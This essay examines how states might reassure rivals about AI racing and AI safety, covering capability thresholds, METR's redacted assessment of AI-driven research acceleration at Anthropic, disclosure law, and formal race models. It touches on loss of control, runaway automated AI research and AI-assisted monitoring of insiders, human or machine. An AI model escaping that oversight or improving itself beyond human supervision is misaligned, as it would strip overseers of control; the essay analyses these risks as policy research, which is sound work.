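# Reassuring rival states about an AI race and about AI safety: where the two aims conflict

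## What rivals fear about each other's AI, and what would calm each fear

Reassurance between states means actions or disclosures meant to reduce a rival's fear of what a state intends or might cause by accident. Governments have tried for decades to reassure rivals about their armies and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because a state that builds advanced AI can alarm others both by seeming to race for dominance and by seeming careless, and a step that eases one fear may worsen the other.

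Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. Before release, its staff run safety evaluations, which are tests of whether the model can do dangerous things, tends to misbehave, or gets past its safeguards. They find that the model can exploit unknown flaws in common software, and find those flaws itself, with little human help. This puts it over a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The company informs its government, which must decide whether to tell its main rival. The rival's banks and power grids run the same software, so a warning would help the rival protect them and would show that the government takes the danger seriously. It would also reveal that the government now has a tool for breaking into banks and power grids.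 If the government says nothing, the secret will last only until a leak or a spy reveals it, and the rival will then learn both that the ability exists and that the government hid it.

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. By September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was naming Mythos and a model from OpenAI as risks to Chinese critical infrastructure, as Martin reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Chen treated the models' abilities as a threat without alleging that anyone had used either model against China.

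*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from the Anthropic announcement and models the dilemma formally, with two competing laboratories in place of two states. One laboratory may find verifiable evidence of a hazard. If it publishes, defenders act on the evidence, and the competitor decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning contains no information about the sender's progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the competitor can treat the warning as evidence that the sender is advanced. In the paper's worked example, the competitor gains 4 units by speeding up if the sender is advanced and loses 6 if it is not, so speeding up benefits it on average when the chance of an advanced sender is above 60%. If every laboratory with a dangerous finding published it, that chance would be 70% after a warning, and the competitor would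 always speed up in response.

Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a competitor chases them, so they keep quiet more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, about 18% of them publish a dangerous finding, against 28% of other laboratories. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60%, where the competitor is indifferent about speeding up, and it does so after about 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts that figure to about 8%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The remedy does not carry over neatly to states, because the channel works by keeping information from the competitor, while a government that wants to calm a rival has to let the rival see what it is doing.

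### Two fears, and why neither implies the other

The racing fear is that a rival is pushing for an AI lead large enough to dominate others. At the extreme, the fear is that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. A government that expects a rival to gain such an advantage may prefer to fight before that happens.

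Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems, makes the fear stronger. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that this possibility gives states a reason both to stop others from starting such a feedback loop and to take risks in starting their own.

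Governments act on these fears even when the fears are mistaken. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a state could gain the feared advantage, since it would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

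The safety fear is that a rival's AI will cause serious harm through accident, loss of control, theft or misuse, whatever the rival intends. People living downwind of a badly run reactor have this kind of fear, even if they don't suspect its operators of malice. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a danger separate from losing the race and from war, and as the one least familiar to scholars of international relations.

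A state that is careful about safety may still seek dominance. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because a healthy lead would leave time to work on safety. A reader in Beijing who believed everything the argument says about safety would still find the fear of a race confirmed. A government that wants AI only to improve its hospitals may, in turn, host a company whose security is so poor that thieves steal its best model. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that a model's performance can improve with little change in how safe it is.

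The fears tend to rise together. A race leaves less time for testing and pulls money and staff away from safety work, as Rendall and colleagues argue, so signs that a state is racing are also some evidence that it is careless. But a state's care over safety is poor evidence that its aims are modest, because a state seeking dominance also has good reason to want AI that obeys it.

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives a demanding list of what a worried outsider would need to believe about an AI developer: that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or lose its technology to thieves who might; that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate; and that it has no present plan to harm others, and if that changed, the signs would appear early enough for others to act. Assurance about accidents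 and theft would address the fear about safety, and assurance about plans would address the fear about racing. Both require honest statements from the developer.

A state's plans are much harder to demonstrate than its testing and security. An inspector can examine those as they stand today, but the racing fear concerns what a state would do with power it does not yet have. Patell and Guest point out that a state's good conduct under present constraints is little evidence of how it would act once AI removes them, and that new leaders take over, or current ones change their minds, as dominance comes within reach. They still see some hope, because a rival is usually unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other side will get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. With that much doubt, modest reassurance may be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

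### Why the fear of sabotage depends on both

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. It attributes these threats to the fear that a state will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, and the fear that a state in control of a highly capable AI will threaten its rivals' survival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the same two motives.

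A little arithmetic shows why calming one fear may not remove the threat. Let *p* be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that the builder loses control, and *d* the chance that a builder who keeps control would use the AI to dominate. The chance of one disaster or the other is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Suppose better safety work cuts *p* from 30% to 10%. If *d* is 10%, the total falls from 37% to 19%. If *d* is 90%, it falls from 93% to 91%, and the rival has nearly as much reason to attack as before. Promises of good intent fail in the same way when the rival expects an accident. (The figures are invented, and the sum treats the two disasters as equally bad.)

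Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think the risk of war would grow if AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### Measures from the Cold War, information in private hands

States have long used confidence-building measures to calm fears of this sort. These are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that reduce secrecy or ease communication between rivals. Unlike arms control, they don't limit what either side may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure.

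Such measures spread during the Cold War. Governments set up direct lines for nuclear crises and invited foreign observers to military exercises, which can look like preparations for an attack from a distance. Later agreements, such as the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, let members fly over one another's territory to collect data on military activity. In each case, the participating states commanded their own troops and knew where they were.

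In August 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the proceedings of a workshop that tried to adapt the idea to AI. Participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society proposed hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models, labels that mark AI-made content, joint attempts to break models, crisis simulations, and shared datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues reasoned that because safety research and performance research are separate, rivals could coordinate on the first while holding back the second. That holds for some techniques but is doubtful for tests of what a model can do. The named authors also came from American and British institutions and companies, with none from China, so the list is one side's guess about what would reassure the other.

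The proceedings do address the largest change since the Cold War, which is that private companies now hold most of the information. A diplomat cannot give assurances about abilities her government doesn't know about, and a government that does know may need the company's consent, or a law, before it can share anything. Companies also publish for their own reasons. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", and a foreign ministry could easily read a warning the same way. Private ownership also does little to separate a company from its state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. A company's blog post can therefore alarm a foreign government before any diplomat has decided what to tell it.

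### Six measures and their likely effects

The table lists six things a state or its companies could do and how each would likely affect a rival's two fears. Each entry is a hypothesis for the later sections to test.

| Measure | Rival's racing fear | Rival's safety fear | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluation results | Rises if scores are high; may fall if they show the developer is behind | Falls, provided outsiders can check the scores | How able the model is, and which dangers the developer can measure |
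| Announcing a crossed threshold | Rises, since the announcement dates an advance | Mixed: the danger becomes real, but the developer looks watchful | The kind of ability reached, and roughly when |
| Delaying release | Uncertain: the developer may be using the model alone in the meantime | Falls for misuse by customers; changes little for theft or loss of control inside the company | Little information, but revenue and market position |
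| Admitting inspectors | Falls if they see enough to rule out a hidden project | Falls | Possibly the most: methods, sites, weak points in security |
| Sharing safety techniques | Falls a little, as a sign of cooperative aims | Falls a little; the giver's own safety fear may fall further | Know-how that may also make the rival's AI more useful |
| Reporting incidents | Rises if the incident shows a new ability | Rises at first; falls later if reports prove prompt and honest | Gaps in safeguards, and what the model managed to do |

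If the reporting is right, delay has already backfired once. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes.

Inspection could do the most to calm both fears, but the access needed to show compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes competing governments as unlikely to give each other deep access and proposes independent auditors as go-betweens.

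Unlike the other measures, sharing safety techniques mainly calms the fears of the state that shares them. When the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, the direct gain in safety came from better-guarded Soviet warheads, which Americans had as much reason as anyone to welcome.

Whether incident reports reveal a state's AI progress to its rivals depends on what counts as an incident. The 2023 workshop left the definition open, but its candidates included a model showing a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, and reporting that would also disclose progress.

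Thresholds give a state more room to keep secrets. Shoker and colleagues suggest that merely defining which capabilities would need extra approval could provide some clarity. Such a list reveals almost no secrets, because it describes models that may not exist yet. The state would have to reveal more later, when a real model crosses one of the thresholds.

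## How safety evaluations and capability thresholds reveal strategic progress

When a developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it publishes a measurement of that model, which outsiders may never have used. The developer has normally defined the threshold in a public policy months earlier, so anyone can look up what the announcement means. A foreign analyst can then place the model on the developer's scale without running it or knowing how the developer built it. The other parts of a safety report add detail, and developers rarely write them with foreign analysts in mind.

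### What each part of a safety report gives away

An outsider learns little from a score on a private test alone, and more if it comes with a human baseline, a record of how people do on the same tasks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much one such figure can change a forecast. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

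A rival state can also estimate the pace of progress from two dated scores. An increase from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means the horizon doubled about every two months, compared with a little less than twice a year since 2019. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The low end would mean almost no progress, and the high end would mean doubling every three weeks. A ministry that reports only the 12-hour estimate will convey much more certainty about its rival's pace than METR has.

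Test dates can reveal when a company began using a model internally, which product launches don't show. From that date, the model could help build its successor. The account of testing effort also matters because a score shows only the minimum a model can do. If testers got a strong result in a few days with simple tools, the developer can probably get a better one with months of work and better tools, and a cautious rival will plan for the better result. The choice of tests also hints at the developer's plans, since a developer is unlikely to pay experts to build a hard test for an ability it doesn't expect to see.

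A developer's safeguards show which dangers it takes seriously enough to spend money on. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that once AI greatly speeds up Anthropic's research, the company intends to record critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or machine. The plan should reassure rival states about safety, but a foreign spy could also infer from it that stealing from the company is about to get harder.

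Safety reports contain little information about computing power, but an analyst can combine them with other documents. The day after Anthropic made public its filing for a stock-market listing, Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) gave Chinese readers the company's computing commitments by supplier: about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It also reported that Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 48% of it on computing and infrastructure, which implies spending of about $7.8 billion.

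### How a threshold puts a private model on a public scale

A threshold reduces all this to a single answer, crossed or not crossed, which helps a foreign reader. Test scores from different companies are hard to compare, and their meaning changes as tests become too easy. A threshold describes what the model, or the company's research, can now do in practice. The developer also puts its credibility behind the answer, after seeing evidence that outsiders can't.

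If a company promises to announce every capability threshold it crosses, and always does so, rivals can infer from each month without an announcement that it hasn't crossed one or hasn't noticed. The company could avoid revealing this by promising nothing, but it would then lose most of the reassurance that thresholds provide.

The information is imprecise, though. A model that has not crossed a threshold may be far below it or just below it. Companies also set their thresholds at different levels, so a company that announces it has crossed one can look ahead of a competitor whose threshold is merely higher.

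### Automated AI research as the hardest case

Developers can report on many dangers without directly revealing much about the speed of their progress. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen measures the model's skill in biology, and readers have to guess what the result implies about the next model. But the danger of automated AI research is that AI will speed up AI development beyond what people can supervise, so measuring the danger means measuring the speed of development. That speed also drives rivals' fears about a race, and a government can't publish the measurement for safety reasons without revealing it to them.

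The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

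METR's public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices about the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models to the data gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

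Based on this and on evidence the team couldn't publish, most of its members concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so a rival government can no longer attribute the acceleration to Anthropic buying chips at a faster rate.

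### What Anthropic removed, and what readers worked out anyway

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether findings depended on the missing material. It reported that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and quoted the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic did not mention foreign governments' fears.

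This was close to the worst possible result for reassurance. The published text kept the figure most likely to frighten a rival (progress twice as fast, mostly because of AI) but left out much of the evidence that could have qualified it or helped an outsider judge how well anyone understood the process. That evidence might not have calmed anyone, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The description of the gaps also reveals information. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things it couldn't discuss, as Zinner notes, so a rival now knows that Anthropic makes such forecasts and that METR counted them as important evidence.

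Readers began to infer more from the published figure within a day. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so any careful foreign analyst could have made the same estimate.

Progress comes partly from more training compute, which grows at a rate *c*, and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same compute and improve at a rate *m*. To double *c* + *m* while *c* stays fixed, *m* has to grow by a factor of 2 + *c*/*m*. If compute supplied between a third and a half of past progress, that factor is 2.5 to 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. She used 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter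 equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the factor for *m*, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raised her estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, so the calculated range of 4 to 9 looks reassuringly close. But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the range would be about 3 to 5. If it mattered half as much, the range would be 8 to 27. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but a military planner who wants a worst case can choose the assumptions that produce one.

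Thomas Kwa of METR had already worked this way in July, starting from a single published number, Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR wrote in its summary of his argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do. Other METR staff disagreed with the assumptions. One objection was that easier coding may only let people test more ideas, without finding good ones any more often.

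### The August report and the November filing

Anthropic had already published an assessment of this danger in August, reporting that AI was speeding up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. Its policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Roughly, the company meets that threshold when it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

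METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. "Less than 2" was therefore true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but added that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

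A public threshold of two gives a company a strong reason to care whether its figure is 1.97 or 2.03, but the measurement is too noisy to distinguish them. If a government used the same wording in a message to a rival, and the rival later saw the private figure, it would probably conclude that the sender had misled it, even though every word was accurate.

Anthropic announced the threshold in the documents for its stock-market listing. On November 2 it added a statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it filed another version saying it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a line saying that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's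 newsroom or on its policy page. The safety document for its newest model, dated November 9, said the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading rather than that particular model.

Anyone comparing the versions could date the change in Anthropic's position to within eight days, but couldn't tell which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. A forecast reveals more about a company's plans than a result does, but it is harder for a rival to interpret.

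Chinese readers did not need diplomats to learn of the November 2 wording, because *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reported it the next day on the technology site DoNews. It also reported Anthropic's statement that the company had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding. Readers therefore got the alarming news and the reassurance together, both from a document that lawyers had written for investors.

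### OpenAI published its figures

On November 18 OpenAI instead published *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how much its researchers used AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, how many experiments staff ran, how much code they changed, and how its models scored on its own version of the capabilities index. Udinmwen (2026) highlighted the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at about three-quarters of the harder coding tasks for the software that runs models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day.

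The breakdown by task shows where agents already save labour and where people are still the bottleneck, which could help a competitor decide where to use its own agents. The spending figures indicate how much computing power OpenAI gives its own staff. The company had openly announced its plans in September. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It justified publication on the grounds that people need to know how AI is driving research inside the laboratories to have a democratic say in it.

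OpenAI did its own measurements, so a suspicious reader has many numbers but no independent confirmation of them. Anthropic gave an independent group access, which makes the group's conclusion credible, but readers can't inspect most of the evidence for it. A foreign government would want detailed results and independent confirmation of them, and neither company provided both.

OpenAI's example weakens the case for redacting results. Competitors can learn from a success rate how well something works, but not how to do it, and OpenAI evidently judged it acceptable to publish many such rates. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's missing evidence was of that kind or closer to instructions. The forecasts look more like results than instructions, though competitors can learn even from a forecast which line of research is worth funding.

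### What the law allows developers to leave out

METR's redactions followed from its agreement with Anthropic, and the main laws on frontier models give developers similar freedom. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the full text for five years. For models used only inside the company, developers must periodically send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and these are exempt from public-records requests.

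New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" to published safety protocols for reasons including public safety, trade secrets and privacy, but officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law.

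Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

All three sets of rules were designed for a company, its home regulator and the public, and a rival state gets whatever the public gets. A company can withhold its rate of progress, the figure another government most wants, as a trade secret. But the rules only permit this redaction, so a government that wanted to keep the figure from a rival couldn't rely on them either. Securities law worked against secrecy, because the threshold determination appeared in a document meant to inform investors of their risks.

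### Would a rival have known anyway?

Talks between governments can also reveal progress, and some participants value them for that. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a July event where former American officials argued for the AI safety talks that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going" and into its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

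Chu's remarks are weak evidence of what American negotiators do now, because she left that post long before the current talks and was defending the talks to an American audience that might think them a waste of time. But her remarks appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper, and a Chinese official who already suspected that safety talks were a way to gather intelligence could quote them.

One objection to this worry is that rivals already know most of what evaluations would reveal, because they can test released models, read papers and filings, and spy. If so, withholding results protects very little and reduces trust among everyone without a spy service. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was unsurprised by METR's finding because people inside the companies had been saying much the same in public. He also noted that extending a published graph of automation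 at Anthropic would have led to a similar result.

Mowshowitz also supplies the best counterevidence. The unreleased models made it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. But they raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, well within the margin of error. Outsiders therefore learned little from the secret data about the size of the acceleration and rather more about whether it would last, which matters most to a state that fears a runaway lead.

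The objection is stronger for headline results than for methods. A competitor can measure how good a released model is, but can't easily work out which training changes made it good. Spying might fill the gap, but a government that learns of an advance this way also learns that the other side hid it, so the discovery doesn't reassure it. Whether knowing a rival's true position makes a race safer is a separate question.

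Withholding evidence has already made one safety report harder to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research, and foreign analysts use this kind of evidence too.

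Even legislators in a friendly country have been refused an unredacted safety assessment. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full METR assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, conceding that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calling this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Chinese officials are unlikely to interpret the redactions more generously than a committee in an allied country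 did.

A developer can avoid some of the damage without handing over the evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier survey figure from Anthropic, proposes that the company state precisely how much it thinks AI speeds up its staff and explain why, even if it has to redact some of the support. This would reveal little about Anthropic's methods, but it would still give a rival a clearer measure of the company's speed, which no wording can avoid when the capability being reported is automated AI research.

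## When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer or more dangerous

A safety report that reveals how far a developer has got may make its rival more careful or less. A state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, because it would probably lose anyway. A state that learns it is almost level could win by cutting a few corners, and the leader has the same temptation once it knows how close its rival is. Formal models of technology races help to show when each effect is larger. A lot depends on whether a small lead is enough to win or luck can easily overturn it.

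### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The team with the highest performance wins and switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

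A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains at most 1 unit of performance, so when μ is 3, many capability gaps are too wide to close by dropping precautions.

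Suppose two states know their own and each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − η)*s*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it sets the two values equal. This gives *s* = Δ/η, or complete safety if Δ is larger than η.

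With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.09 lets the leader choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. A gap of 0.45 lowers the risk to 50%, and a gap of 0.9 lowers it to zero.

If each state knows only its own capability, the leader can't respond to the gap. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A strong state is more careful because it expects to win, while a weak one takes more risk. Publishing both capabilities can then lower or raise the risk, depending on what they are. If a leader at 1.33 and a rival at 1.24 don't know each other's capability, the leader chooses safety of 0.7 and the risk is 30%. If both find out, the risk rises to 90%. For a leader at 0.95 and a rival at 0.05, the risk is 50% when neither knows the other's capability, because the leader has to allow for the much stronger rival it might face. The risk falls to zero once both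 know.

The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two states with enmity of 0.9. In the "unknown" column, states don't even know their own capability. This could happen early on, when nobody can tell whether their resources suit the problem.

| Maximum capability μ | Unknown | Privately known | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
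| 1 | 44.4% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| 1.44 | 20.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 13.4% | 27.0% |

Ignorance is safest at every level of μ, the importance of capability. Public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge when capability matters little, but about twice as dangerous when it matters a lot. With private knowledge, a reckless winner has to be weak, so its rival must be weak too, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ². With public knowledge, the danger comes from the two states being close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

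Armstrong and colleagues concluded that extra information tends to increase the danger, though they noted that public knowledge could be safer when enmity and the importance of capability were both low.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped two of its assumptions: that the state with the better performance always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their version, the weaker performer can also win. A state with a given lead in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

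At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches the 100% in the race that Armstrong and colleagues described.

In a race without luck, two equally capable states that know they are equal are the most dangerous pair, because with no gap between them they choose zero safety. A little luck makes them much safer. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s* to it. But it already wins half the time, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Setting the gain equal to this reduction gives *s* = 2/(*m*η), again up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, both states choose complete safety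 until *m* passes about 2.2, and their safety level then falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk usually rises with decisiveness, and that states are never worse off for not knowing their own capability. Whether states are safer knowing each other's capability depends on *m*. In their plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. When luck matters more, states that know they are close become careful quickly, because neither can be confident that cutting corners will help. Weak states that don't know their rivals' capability adjust more slowly.

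The published article and the August 2023 working paper give the same parameters and the same crossing point, *m* = 6. That number has no meaning outside the model, because nobody can convert a real research programme into units of *m*. The choice of μ is also unusual. At μ = 1.44, private and public knowledge carry almost exactly the same risk when luck plays no part, as the table shows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues label that common level on the working paper's plot. The extra danger from public knowledge therefore appears above *m* = 6 and fades as *m* grows further. With μ = 3 it would remain, and with μ = 1 public knowledge would end up slightly safer. A government deciding whether to publish would need to know how much capability matters as well as how decisive the race is.

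### When caution looks like a lead

In the model, when each state knows only its own capability, more capable states choose more safety. This suggests that a rival who sees a state being unusually cautious could reasonably suspect that state of being ahead. The model doesn't show this directly, because neither state sees how careful the other is before choosing its own level of safety.

The race without luck shows what could happen if one state did see its rival's choice of safety. A state with a capability of 1.24 that can't observe its rival chooses safety of 0.65. Suppose it now discovers that the rival has chosen 0.7. Since *s* = *x*/1.9 when η is 0.9, it can work out that the rival is ahead, with a capability of 1.33, and that it could win the race by cutting its own safety to just under 0.61.

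States that expected others to watch them would choose differently. A strong state might hide its precautions or take fewer of them, and a weak one might make a show of caution to seem too far ahead to catch. The model can't predict which would happen, because Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each state knows as given and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work.

Ding's model of safety warnings does let laboratories choose whether to warn others. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk of accidents, even though some of them provoke the competitor. The laboratory suffers part of the harm from provoking the competitor, so it warns only when the protection outweighs that harm. Outside rewards can reverse this result. In Ding's example, a moderate reward for reporting leaves accident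 risk 0.02 percentage points lower than if nobody could warn, but a larger one leaves it 0.08 points higher. Ding also assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the lead were out of reach, news of it would discourage the competitor, much as a wide gap does in the race models.

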